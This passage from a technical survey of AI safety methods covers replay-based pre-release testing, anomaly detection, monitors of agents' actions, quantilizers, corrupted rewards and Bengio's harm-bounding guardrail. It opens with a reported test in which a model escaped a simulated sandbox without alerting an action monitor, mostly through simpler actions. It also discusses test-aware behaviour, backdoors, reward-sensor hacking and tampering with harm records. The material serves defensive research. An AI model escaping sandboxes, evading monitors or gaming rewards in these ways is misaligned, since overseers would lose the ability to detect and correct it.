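A failure also has to be noticed before anyone can count it. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so a count based on its alerts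 would mainly miss the simpler ones.

Wu and Hilton suggest a different approach to models that behave well only when an input looks like a test. A developer could define a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment, then estimate the probability that the model would do something catastrophic on an input drawn from it. That probability might be extremely small, so estimating it would need much better methods than those available for small transformers.

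A more practical option is to make the test resemble deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model and measures how often it misbehaves. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. These figures cover only misbehavior whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replayed conversations also came much closer to matching how often the model suspected a test in real use. Tasks that use outside tools are harder to simulate because the files and websites involved may have changed.

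Outside researchers can't usually see a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The simulated rates were still informative about misbehavior in real use.

Replay is still plain sampling, and OpenAI notes that it covers only risks above a certain frequency, while targeted tests can examine much rarer ones. Importance sampling over the model's replies could extend replay to rarer failures, because we can compute how likely the model is to give any particular reply to a stored conversation. This could reveal a reply that occurs once in a million attempts, but not a failure that depends on a conversation nobody has had yet.

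## Anomaly detection: modelling what is normal

No test can reveal a failure that depends on an input nobody has thought of, but a monitor may detect that input when it arrives. Anomaly detection fits a model to normal inputs or normal behavior and flags anything improbable under that model. It doesn't need examples of failures, which helps when failures are scarce or each one is different.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as any x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the distribution of normal data and τ is a threshold. The review notes that some researchers distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. The same methods flag all three, although people running a safety monitor would usually want an alarm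 only for the dog.

### False alarms and misses

A detector can raise a false alarm on a normal input or miss an anomaly. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic is in a language that few users speak, and one request in a million is a real attack. A model fitted with reverse KL can drop this rare but normal mode, and the detector will then flag every request in that language. A million requests would produce 10,000 false alarms and at most one genuine alarm.

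The general formula for the share of alarms that are genuine is

a · d / [a · d + (1 − a) · f]

where a is the share of inputs that are anomalies, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With a at one in a million, even a perfect detection rate requires a false-alarm rate of one in a million before half of the alarms are genuine.

A model that spreads its mass too widely makes the opposite error. In the earlier example with clusters at −4 and 4, the broad bell curve peaks at 0, in the gap between them. It assigns 0 a density 1.6 times as high as at the center of a cluster, although the true density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower. No density threshold could flag an anomaly at 0 without also flagging every normal input.

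### Minimum-volume sets

Instead of choosing τ directly, a developer can choose the share α of normal inputs that should pass, which sets the false-alarm rate at 1 − α. Many different regions contain 95% of the normal data. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, study how to find the smallest:

G* = the region G with the least volume, among those with P(G) ≥ α

Except when a stretch of constant density lies exactly at the threshold, this is the region where the density exceeds some threshold.

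For the two clusters, the smallest region containing 95% of the mass is a pair of intervals, each extending 1.96 on either side of a cluster's center. Their total length is 7.8. A single interval from −5.6 to 5.6 has the same false-alarm rate but a length of 11.3. If anomalies are equally likely anywhere between −10 and 10, the pair misses 39% of them and the single interval misses 56%.

The smallest region is best here because the anomalies are spread evenly, so the chance of missing one is proportional to the region's volume. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that finding such a region can be treated as a classification problem. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that many classic detectors implicitly assume anomalies are uniformly distributed. An attacker who imitates normal traffic violates this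 assumption. Attacks distributed exactly like one of the two clusters would pass 95% of the time.

### High density is not the same as typical

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a very dense region can contain almost no probability if it is small enough. In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, each sample is a list of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The densest point is the origin, where the density is about e^500, or 10^217, times that of an ordinary sample. Yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of between 29 and 34 from the origin, close to √1000, or about 31.6.

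The probability of landing at distance r is proportional to

r^999 · exp(−r²/2)

The first factor is the surface area of a sphere of radius r, up to a constant, and the second is the density on that surface. Area grows so quickly in 1,000 dimensions that the product peaks at r = √999, far from the densest point.

The most likely long sequence can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences nearly always contain about 600 heads. A detector that flags only low-probability sequences would accept 1,000 heads as the most normal sequence.

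### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this type of detector could fail badly on images. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers.

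The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned an average house number about 10^994 times the likelihood of an average photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other families of generative model behaved similarly. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

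*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the problem in terms of entropy ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different source than the training data). For a model m, normal data P and other data Q, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q equals

KL(Q‖m) − KL(P‖m) + H(Q) − H(P)

If Q is much simpler than P, the difference in entropy can outweigh the difference in KL divergence. Suppose m matches the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian P perfectly, and the data from Q have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. KL(Q‖m) is then 318 nats and KL(P‖m) is zero, but Q's entropy is 693 nats lower than P's. The unfamiliar data therefore have an average log-likelihood 375 nats higher than that of the normal data, even though the model has no errors.

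### Typicality tests

One response is to flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), a batch of N inputs counts as typical if

|−(1/N) Σ ln p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

Here H(p) is the entropy, the average of −ln p(x), which they estimate from the training set. They draw many batches from normal data held back from training and set ε so that about 99% of them pass.

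| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 flagged | Batches of 10 flagged | Batches of 25 flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 1% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3–5% |

The test reliably detected the house numbers in batches of ten. In the last row it flagged letters less often than clothing, because the two sets had almost identical likelihoods.

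Testing in batches works well if all the inputs come from one new source, such as a faulty camera. It is less useful for finding a single attack among ordinary requests, because 24 normal inputs would dilute one anomaly in a batch of 25.

The test also reduces each input to a single number. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a list of 1,000 ones is √1000 from the origin, so it passes, but no real sample would consist of identical values. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a fuller test for models that generate data by transforming random noise. The test runs an input backward through the model and checks whether the resulting noise has the expected distribution, which a list of identical values would not have.

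### Likelihood ratios

Another response is to compare two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to recognizing DNA from unknown bacteria. The paper found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the bases G and C, which is a poor guide to whether the species is known. In pictures of clothing, likelihood depended mostly on how much of the picture was empty background.

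To remove this effect, they trained a second model on copies of the data in which they had replaced some values at random, usually 10% to 20%. This damages the distinctive patterns but leaves the general background. The score is then

ln p(x) − ln b(x)

where b is the background model, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly looks more anomalous than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the normal data were clothing and the anomalies were handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.09 to 0.99. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, it rose from 0.095 to 0.93, but for bacteria it rose only from 0.63 to 0.76. At a true-positive rate of 80% on the bacteria, the false-positive rate was still 47%, down from 66%.

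There is a theoretical reason to prefer a ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an anomaly are

[a/(1 − a)] · [p(x|anomaly)/p(x|normal)]

where a is again the share of anomalies. Knowing only how likely x is among normal data leaves the numerator unknown. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this with normal data from a bell curve centered on 0 and anomalies from one centered on 2. The perfect model of the normal data has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centered far to the left fits the normal data terribly, but it ranks larger values as more anomalous and reaches 0.92.

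Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the density of response times, per second, is 0.5 at 0.01 seconds and 0.002 at 10 seconds, so the slow response looks more anomalous. If time is measured on a natural-log scale instead, the densities are 0.005 and 0.02, and the fast response looks more anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that some reversible change of representation can give each point almost any density. Even a perfect density model is therefore not enough to determine which inputs are anomalies. A ratio of two densities at the same point avoids the problem, because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor.

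A drawback of the ratio is that the developer has to choose the background model. Le Lan and Dinh describe this choice as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed, and plain density scoring as the special case in which that guess is a uniform distribution.

### Where the problem stands in 2025 and 2026

None of these corrections works everywhere. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared them on ten pairs of image datasets, using one type of generative model. The table gives the AUROC for four of the pairs, with the normal data named first.

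| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The typicality test corrected the failure on the first pair but made results on the second worse than guessing. The likelihood ratio failed on the last pair, where plain likelihood was nearly perfect. The type of model also matters. Plain likelihood scored 0.88 for clothing and digits here, but 0.09 in the experiments of Ren and colleagues.

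Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, and adds more to images that look less like the normal data. A separate network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, measures this similarity. The method was about as accurate when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and scored only the noise. The similarity score alone also matched or beat the full method on nearly every pair, so most of the success comes from the pretrained network's features rather than from the density model.

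*LACToS* (2026) still describes typicality as more effective than likelihood for whole images, especially in high dimensions. *SCOPED* (2025) adapts the idea to diffusion models, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to the features of pretrained networks. The second paper uses a ratio that compares how steeply log density slopes at an input with how sharply it curves. The ratio is close to 1 for ordinary samples from a standard Gaussian, but far from 1 at the densest point, where the slope is zero.

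Uncorrected likelihood can also work well in some scientific applications. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), likelihood closely tracked how unfamiliar each test set was and how well a separate model performed on that set. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found that the joint likelihood of an input and a model's prediction correlated with the prediction's error once the diffusion model had trained long enough.

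Using a classifier's uncertainty instead of a density doesn't solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A method based on distances between the network's features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, because training hadn't taught the network to tell cats from dogs. They also tested 14 larger classifiers, with thresholds that let 95% of normal images pass. On average, methods based on uncertainty missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

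### Generated anomalies

A developer can also create artificial anomalies and train a detector to separate them from normal data. The detector then learns the distribution that these anomalies cover. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that detectors trained on perturbed images fail on some other datasets.

Li, Lu and colleagues observed the same limitation when the training anomalies were real images. They taught a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

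In another of their experiments, training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images improved detection on most datasets but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. For a system that should cope with a new camera or bad weather, the lost accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

### Internal activations and agents' action logs

A language model can produce an ordinary-looking reply in an unusual way, so mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual internal activity instead of unusual text. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the goal is only to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, and explaining it is left to other methods. Researchers can't easily obtain naturally deceptive models, so they often test detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a chosen trigger. A detector that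 finds planted backdoors may not find problems that arise on their own.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that learned from a model's activations in a trusted setting and then, in a new setting, flagged cases that differed substantially from the trusted ones. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

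Anomaly detection can also use logs of AI agents' actions. *TrajAD* (2026) checks an agent after each step and can stop it before the next. It creates training examples by introducing a fault into a good sequence of actions and letting the sequence continue. The specialized detector was better at spotting these anomalies than general-purpose language models, which struggled. Like other detectors trained on generated anomalies, it could miss a failure that doesn't resemble any of the introduced faults.

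In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network to detect plans that don't suit the task or whose steps don't fit together. The network checks a plan in 32 milliseconds, 17 to 27 times faster than a language model judge. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.88 to 0.94 on test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans. Standard methods that learn without labels scored at most 0.69, compared with 0.67 for a detector that flags every plan.

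Scores on balanced sets are a poor guide to how many alarms would be genuine in use. An F1 score of 0.9 could mean that a detector catches 90% of bad plans and flags 10% of good ones. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 1% of that detector's alarms would be genuine. On the unbalanced test sets, Trajectory Guard caught 86% to 92% of failures, but these rates do not measure false alarms.

*LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, lets users choose the threshold for flagging an anomaly, because catching more anomalies usually means accepting more false alarms. When incidents are very rare, there may be no acceptable threshold. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, described earlier, found four serious incidents. A detector that flagged 10% of normal transcripts would have raised about 48 million false alarms. For people to have only 100 false alarms to review, the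 detector could flag only about one in 5 million normal transcripts.

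## Planning with imperfect models and goals

A monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen. Developers can also try to prevent failures earlier by changing how the agent plans. A planner compares possible courses of action using a world model, which predicts their results, and a reward, which scores the predicted results. Either the world model or the reward can be wrong.

### How planning finds errors in a world model

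A learned world model is usually accurate in situations like those in its training data, but a search for the highest predicted reward can lead far from them. Suppose a warehouse robot's model was trained on records of people driving carts. Nobody in the records drove down the stairs, so the model has to extrapolate, and it wrongly predicts a fast, smooth descent. The error would be harmless if the robot copied the drivers, since it would never use the stairs, but a planner that compares all routes will choose the stairs because of the error.

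Errors in the model have more chances to matter when plans are longer. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 10^10 plans. If the model greatly overrates one plan in a million, a planner that looks at 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding an overrated one, while a planner that searches all the plans has 10,000 to choose from.

Planning with an imperfect model resembles selecting on a faulty proxy reward, but correcting the reward wouldn't remove the problem. When the model's prediction is wrong, even a perfect reward scores the plan on a result that won't happen.

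### Quantilizing one step at a time

When a quantilizer chooses plans, its density-ratio cap depends on whether it ranks single actions or whole plans. Let τ be a sequence of actions and their results, with probability p(τ) under the base distribution and s(τ) after selection. The environment's own probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves a product over the steps:

s(τ)/p(τ) = Π s(action at step t)/p(action at step t)

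Quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 can make each action up to 10 times more likely than under the base distribution, so a ten-step sequence can become up to 10^10 times more likely. Quantilizing whole plans at q = 0.1 can make a sequence at most 10 times more likely.

For example, suppose an accident requires ten unusual actions in a row, and a human operator takes each one 10% of the time. The operator then causes the accident once in 10 billion attempts. If each of these actions has the highest predicted reward at its step, a quantilizer that works step by step causes the accident every time. One that ranks whole plans causes it at most once in a billion attempts.

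Ranking whole plans also gives more reward for the same cap than ranking each step separately. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each step's reward independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top tenth of whole plans has an average total reward of 5.5, with a cap of 10. Ranking each step separately under the same overall cap requires q = 0.79 at every step, which gives an average total of 3.6. Using q = 0.1 at every step raises the average total to 17.5, but it also raises the cap to 10^10.

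The cap on whole plans holds even if the world model is wrong, because the model affects only how plans are ranked. If the drivers never use the stairs, the quantilizer never does either. But an agent that carries out only the first action of each plan and then draws a new one makes a new selection at every step, so the factors can multiply again.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control addresses settings where the harm depends on the states an agent visits. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state s has a known reward r(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The penalty averages at most k under a base policy, such as a human's way of acting.

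Let b(s) be the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, and z(s) the share that the agent spends there, with later steps counting for less. The agent's guaranteed performance is

Σ z(s) r(s) − k · max [z(s)/b(s)]

In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor, as in the proof for a single decision. A quantilal policy maximizes this guarantee, so it limits how often each state is visited instead of the probability of whole sequences.

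Suppose the base policy spends 89% of its time in corridors with a reward of 0, 10% at a workstation with a reward of 1, and 1% in an unfamiliar room with a reward of 2. Let k be 0.05, and suppose the agent can divide its time in any way. Always staying in the room guarantees 2 − 0.05 · 100 = −3, and copying the base policy guarantees 0.07. The quantilal policy avoids the corridors and spends 9.1 times as much time as the base policy in each of the other two places. This puts it at the workstation 91% of the time and in the room 9% of the time, which guarantees 0.64.

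In a real building the agent has to cross the corridors, so it can't divide its time freely. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* handles this with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program solves for f(s,a), the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. One set of constraints makes these shares consistent with the transition probabilities, and another keeps the agent out of states that the base policy never visits. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability f(s,a) divided by the total share of time spent in s. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximizing.

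These proofs depend on correct transition probabilities, so quantilal control protects against a wrong reward but not a wrong world model. It also assumes that the penalty depends on individual states. If the harm comes from a combination of events, the state has to include a record of them, which can make the number of states enormous.

### When some states report the wrong reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

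No agent can cope with errors in its observed rewards without some assumption about those errors. The proof is that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every environment has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts identically in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. So can one that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its estimate of the true reward. It cannot check which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

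Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least d, and stays there. Under the assumption about high rewards, at least a share 1 − d of the states qualify. If a share c of all states is corrupt, the average true reward is at least

d · [1 − c/(1 − d)]

This lower bound is highest at d = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1.

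Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, the goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and its softmax version picks higher-valued actions more often without always taking the best. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

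| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, d = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, d = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers did far better when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one. Results varied widely between runs because the agent picks a tile and stays on it. The result for one goal tile at d = 0.8 is odd, because only the goal and the corrupt tile pass that threshold, and an even choice between them should have earned about 0.45. The agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile in most runs.

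Extending this method to choose at random among whole policies is not safe. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, many high-scoring policies will get their reward from it, and a random draw will probably pick one of them. Everitt and colleagues instead require the candidate policies to earn their rewards in separate sets of states. Finding these sets requires evaluating every policy that depends only on the current state, so they call this approach impractical.

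Better information can remove the need for randomness. If the agent can learn a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, it can compare the reports. When at most m states are corrupt, the agent can find the true reward by taking a majority vote among reports from more than 2m states. This works for faulty sensors, but not if the people giving the reports all share the same mistake.

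### Planning as inference and good luck

Planning as inference treats the choice of a plan as a problem of probability. It tilts the distribution of whole sequences that the base policy and the environment would produce together:

w(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(r(τ)/beta)

The agent acts as it would in a sequence drawn from w, so planners can use methods for sampling from complicated distributions.

The formula has a flaw when results depend on chance. The probability p(τ) includes both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and tilting changes both, although the agent controls only its actions. Suppose it can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays +10 or −10 at even odds. With beta = 1, the formula judges each action by its soft value, ln E[exp(r)]. For the gamble this is

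ln [½ exp(10) + ½ exp(−10)] ≈ 10 − ln 2 ≈ 9.3

The sure reward has a soft value of 1. If both actions are equally likely under the base policy, the agent gambles 99.98% of the time, even though the gamble's mean reward is 0. In the tilted distribution, the gamble pays −10 only about two times in a billion, as if the agent could choose the outcome.

The standard correction keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and tilts only the actions. This gives the usual KL-penalized objective, with a penalty only on the agent's own choices. The value Q of an action a in state s is a plain average over what may happen next, and the exponential appears only in the value V of a state, where the agent has a choice:

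Q(s,a) = E[r + V(s′)]

V(s) = beta · ln Σ p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/beta)

Here s′ is the next state. The gamble is now worth 0 and the sure reward 1, so the agent takes the sure reward 73% of the time at beta = 1, and nearly always at beta = 0.1. The flaw doesn't arise when a language model writes a reply without outside tools, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text.

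The same optimism appears when the uncertainty is in the planner's knowledge. Suppose two world models are equally plausible, and one predicts +10 for a plan while the other predicts −10. Tilting over both gives the plan a soft value of about 9.3 and puts nearly all the weight on the model with the better prediction. The correction brings the value back to 0. A developer who also wants caution can reverse the signs and use −ln E[exp(−r)], which gives the plan a value of about −9.3.

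### Four rules for risky plans

Reversing the signs gives bad results extra weight, but planners more often use three other methods. Worst-case planning, also called robust planning, chooses the plan whose worst possible result is least bad. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average of the worst 5% of results. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, and the planner chooses the plan with the highest average result among those that stay within the limit.

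Suppose a delivery robot has four options. The chance constraint allows at most a 1% probability of a loss.

| Plan | Usual reward | Rare loss | Average | Worst case | CVaR at 5% | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Worst case |
| Slow route | 10 | −100 (0.1%) | 9.89 | −100 | 7.8 | CVaR |
| Fast route | 40 | −50 (5%) | 35.5 | −50 | −50 | Highest average |
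| Shortcut | 30 | −1,000 (0.5%) | 24.85 | −1,000 | −73 | Chance constraint |

Planning for the strict worst case leads to paralysis. It ignores probabilities, so the robot would stay parked even if the slow route caused an accident only once in a billion trips. Staying parked isn't always safe either. If the robot is on a railway crossing, every option, including waiting, may end in disaster, and worst-case planning ranks them equally. Robust planning therefore usually considers a limited set of plausible models instead of every conceivable one, and the result depends on which models the developer includes.

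The chance constraint has the opposite weakness, because it counts losses but ignores their size. It rules out the fast route and accepts the shortcut, even though the shortcut's accidents are 20 times as bad. A developer could set a separate, stricter limit for large losses.

CVaR takes both probability and size into account. It also equals the lowest average reward possible if the model's probabilities are wrong but no result is more than 20 times as likely as the model predicts. For the shortcut, this worst case raises the accident rate from 0.5% to 10%, so the average reward is 0.1 · (−1,000) + 0.9 · 30 = −73. CVaR is thus worst-case planning with a density-ratio cap, applied here to the world instead of the agent.

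The cap protects only the average, and only against errors up to its limit. If the shortcut's accident rate in the model were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the shortcut's CVaR would be 19.7, and the rule would choose it over the slow route. The true average, 24.85, would still be above 19.7, but the robot would risk the disaster that the developer had used CVaR to avoid.

### Meeting an aspiration instead of maximizing

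In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) give the agent an aspiration instead of a quantity to maximize. The user chooses several measures, and the aspiration is a range of acceptable expected totals for them. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

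Before acting, the planner finds reference policies whose expected totals surround a point inside the aspiration. If there is only one measure, these can be the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals. At each step, the agent picks a candidate action by any method the developer likes. If that action would push the expected total out of range, the agent chooses at random between it and other actions that bring the total back.

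Suppose the aspiration is an expected total between 4 and 6. The freely chosen action can't lead to less than 8, and another action can't lead to more than 3. If later steps hold the expected totals to exactly 8 and 3, taking the freely chosen action 60% of the time and the other 40% gives an expected total of 6. The agent then keeps the narrower goal for the action it took and repeats the procedure at the next step.

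Dima and colleagues prove that this meets any feasible aspiration if the environment is finite, the agent can't return to an earlier state, and the planner knows all the transition probabilities. The guarantee covers only averages. A shopper who comes home with nothing half of the time and 20 apples the other half also buys ten on average, so Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions with low variance. The measures can also be events, in which case the aspiration becomes a set of chance constraints, such as a success probability of at least 90% and an accident probability of at most 1%.

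Because the candidate actions can be chosen freely, the choice can take safety criteria into account. One criterion is the agent's disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable it could make the future from a given state if it tried or malfunctioned. Another is the distance from a default policy that the agent learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing such measures outright, because that would reintroduce extreme optimization. They suggest choosing at random, with a preference for safer actions, and compare this to quantilizing.

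An agent given a fixed target can also end up maximizing its chance of reaching it. For example, an agent told to make 100 paperclips may take extreme steps to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.999%. An aspiration can rule this out by also setting an upper limit on the probability of success. But an aspiration close to the highest feasible total gives little protection, because only near-maximal plans can meet it. Even a moderate aspiration can be harmful if the user has left something important out of it.

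In published numerical tests on small random environments, the number of reference policies the planner had to try grew roughly in line with the number of measures. The tests didn't measure whether the safety criteria prevent accidents.

### A cautious bound on harm

Quantilizers and aspirations limit how hard an agent optimizes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it, without changing the agent itself. The guardrail weights many theories about the world by their posterior probability, meaning how plausible each is given the data so far. It then looks for a plausible theory that predicts harm from the action.

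Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an action's probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 20% and 90%, respectively. The weighted average is 2.8%, so a guardrail that used this average would allow the action under a limit of 5%. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps.

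| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | First and second | 20% |
| 0.005 | All three | 90% |

This is worst-case planning over a set of plausible models. It needs an accurate representation of the alternative theories, not just the best one that a maximizer would search for, because dropping the second theory would hide the danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability, which is the kind of task GFlowNets address.

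They prove that the true probability of harm stays below the bound at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof relies on the fact that the chance of the true theory's posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. The data don't have to be independent, but the true theory must be on the list, and the guardrail must calculate the posteriors exactly.

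α may have to be very small. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10^-8, so theories with almost no support can rule out an action. This brings back some of the paralysis of strict worst-case planning.

The only experiment uses a game with ten levers. A lever's average reward depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 theories. The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over theories. For the theorem to apply with δ = 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005, so the guarantee covers only values that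 make the guardrail overcautious.

The guardrail could help with an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as actual harm and another defines it as recorded harm. No data can distinguish the two theories while the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

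### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has been developing this approach since 2025 under the name Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They aim to build a system that is highly intelligent but has little goal-directedness and little means to act.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a safety argument for it. The core of the design is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, another component rewrites most sources as reports, such as "this author claimed X", and keeps X itself as a separate hypothesis. This is meant to lead the predictor to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. No training signal may depend on what happens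 after anyone uses a prediction, so that training never rewards a prediction for steering events.

A guardrail then compares the predicted risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln [P/(1 − P)], by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, because the log-odds rise by 1.12. It allows an answer that raises the probability from 30% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by 0.85, even though that answer adds far more risk. A developer may therefore need a limit on the absolute probability as well.

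The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

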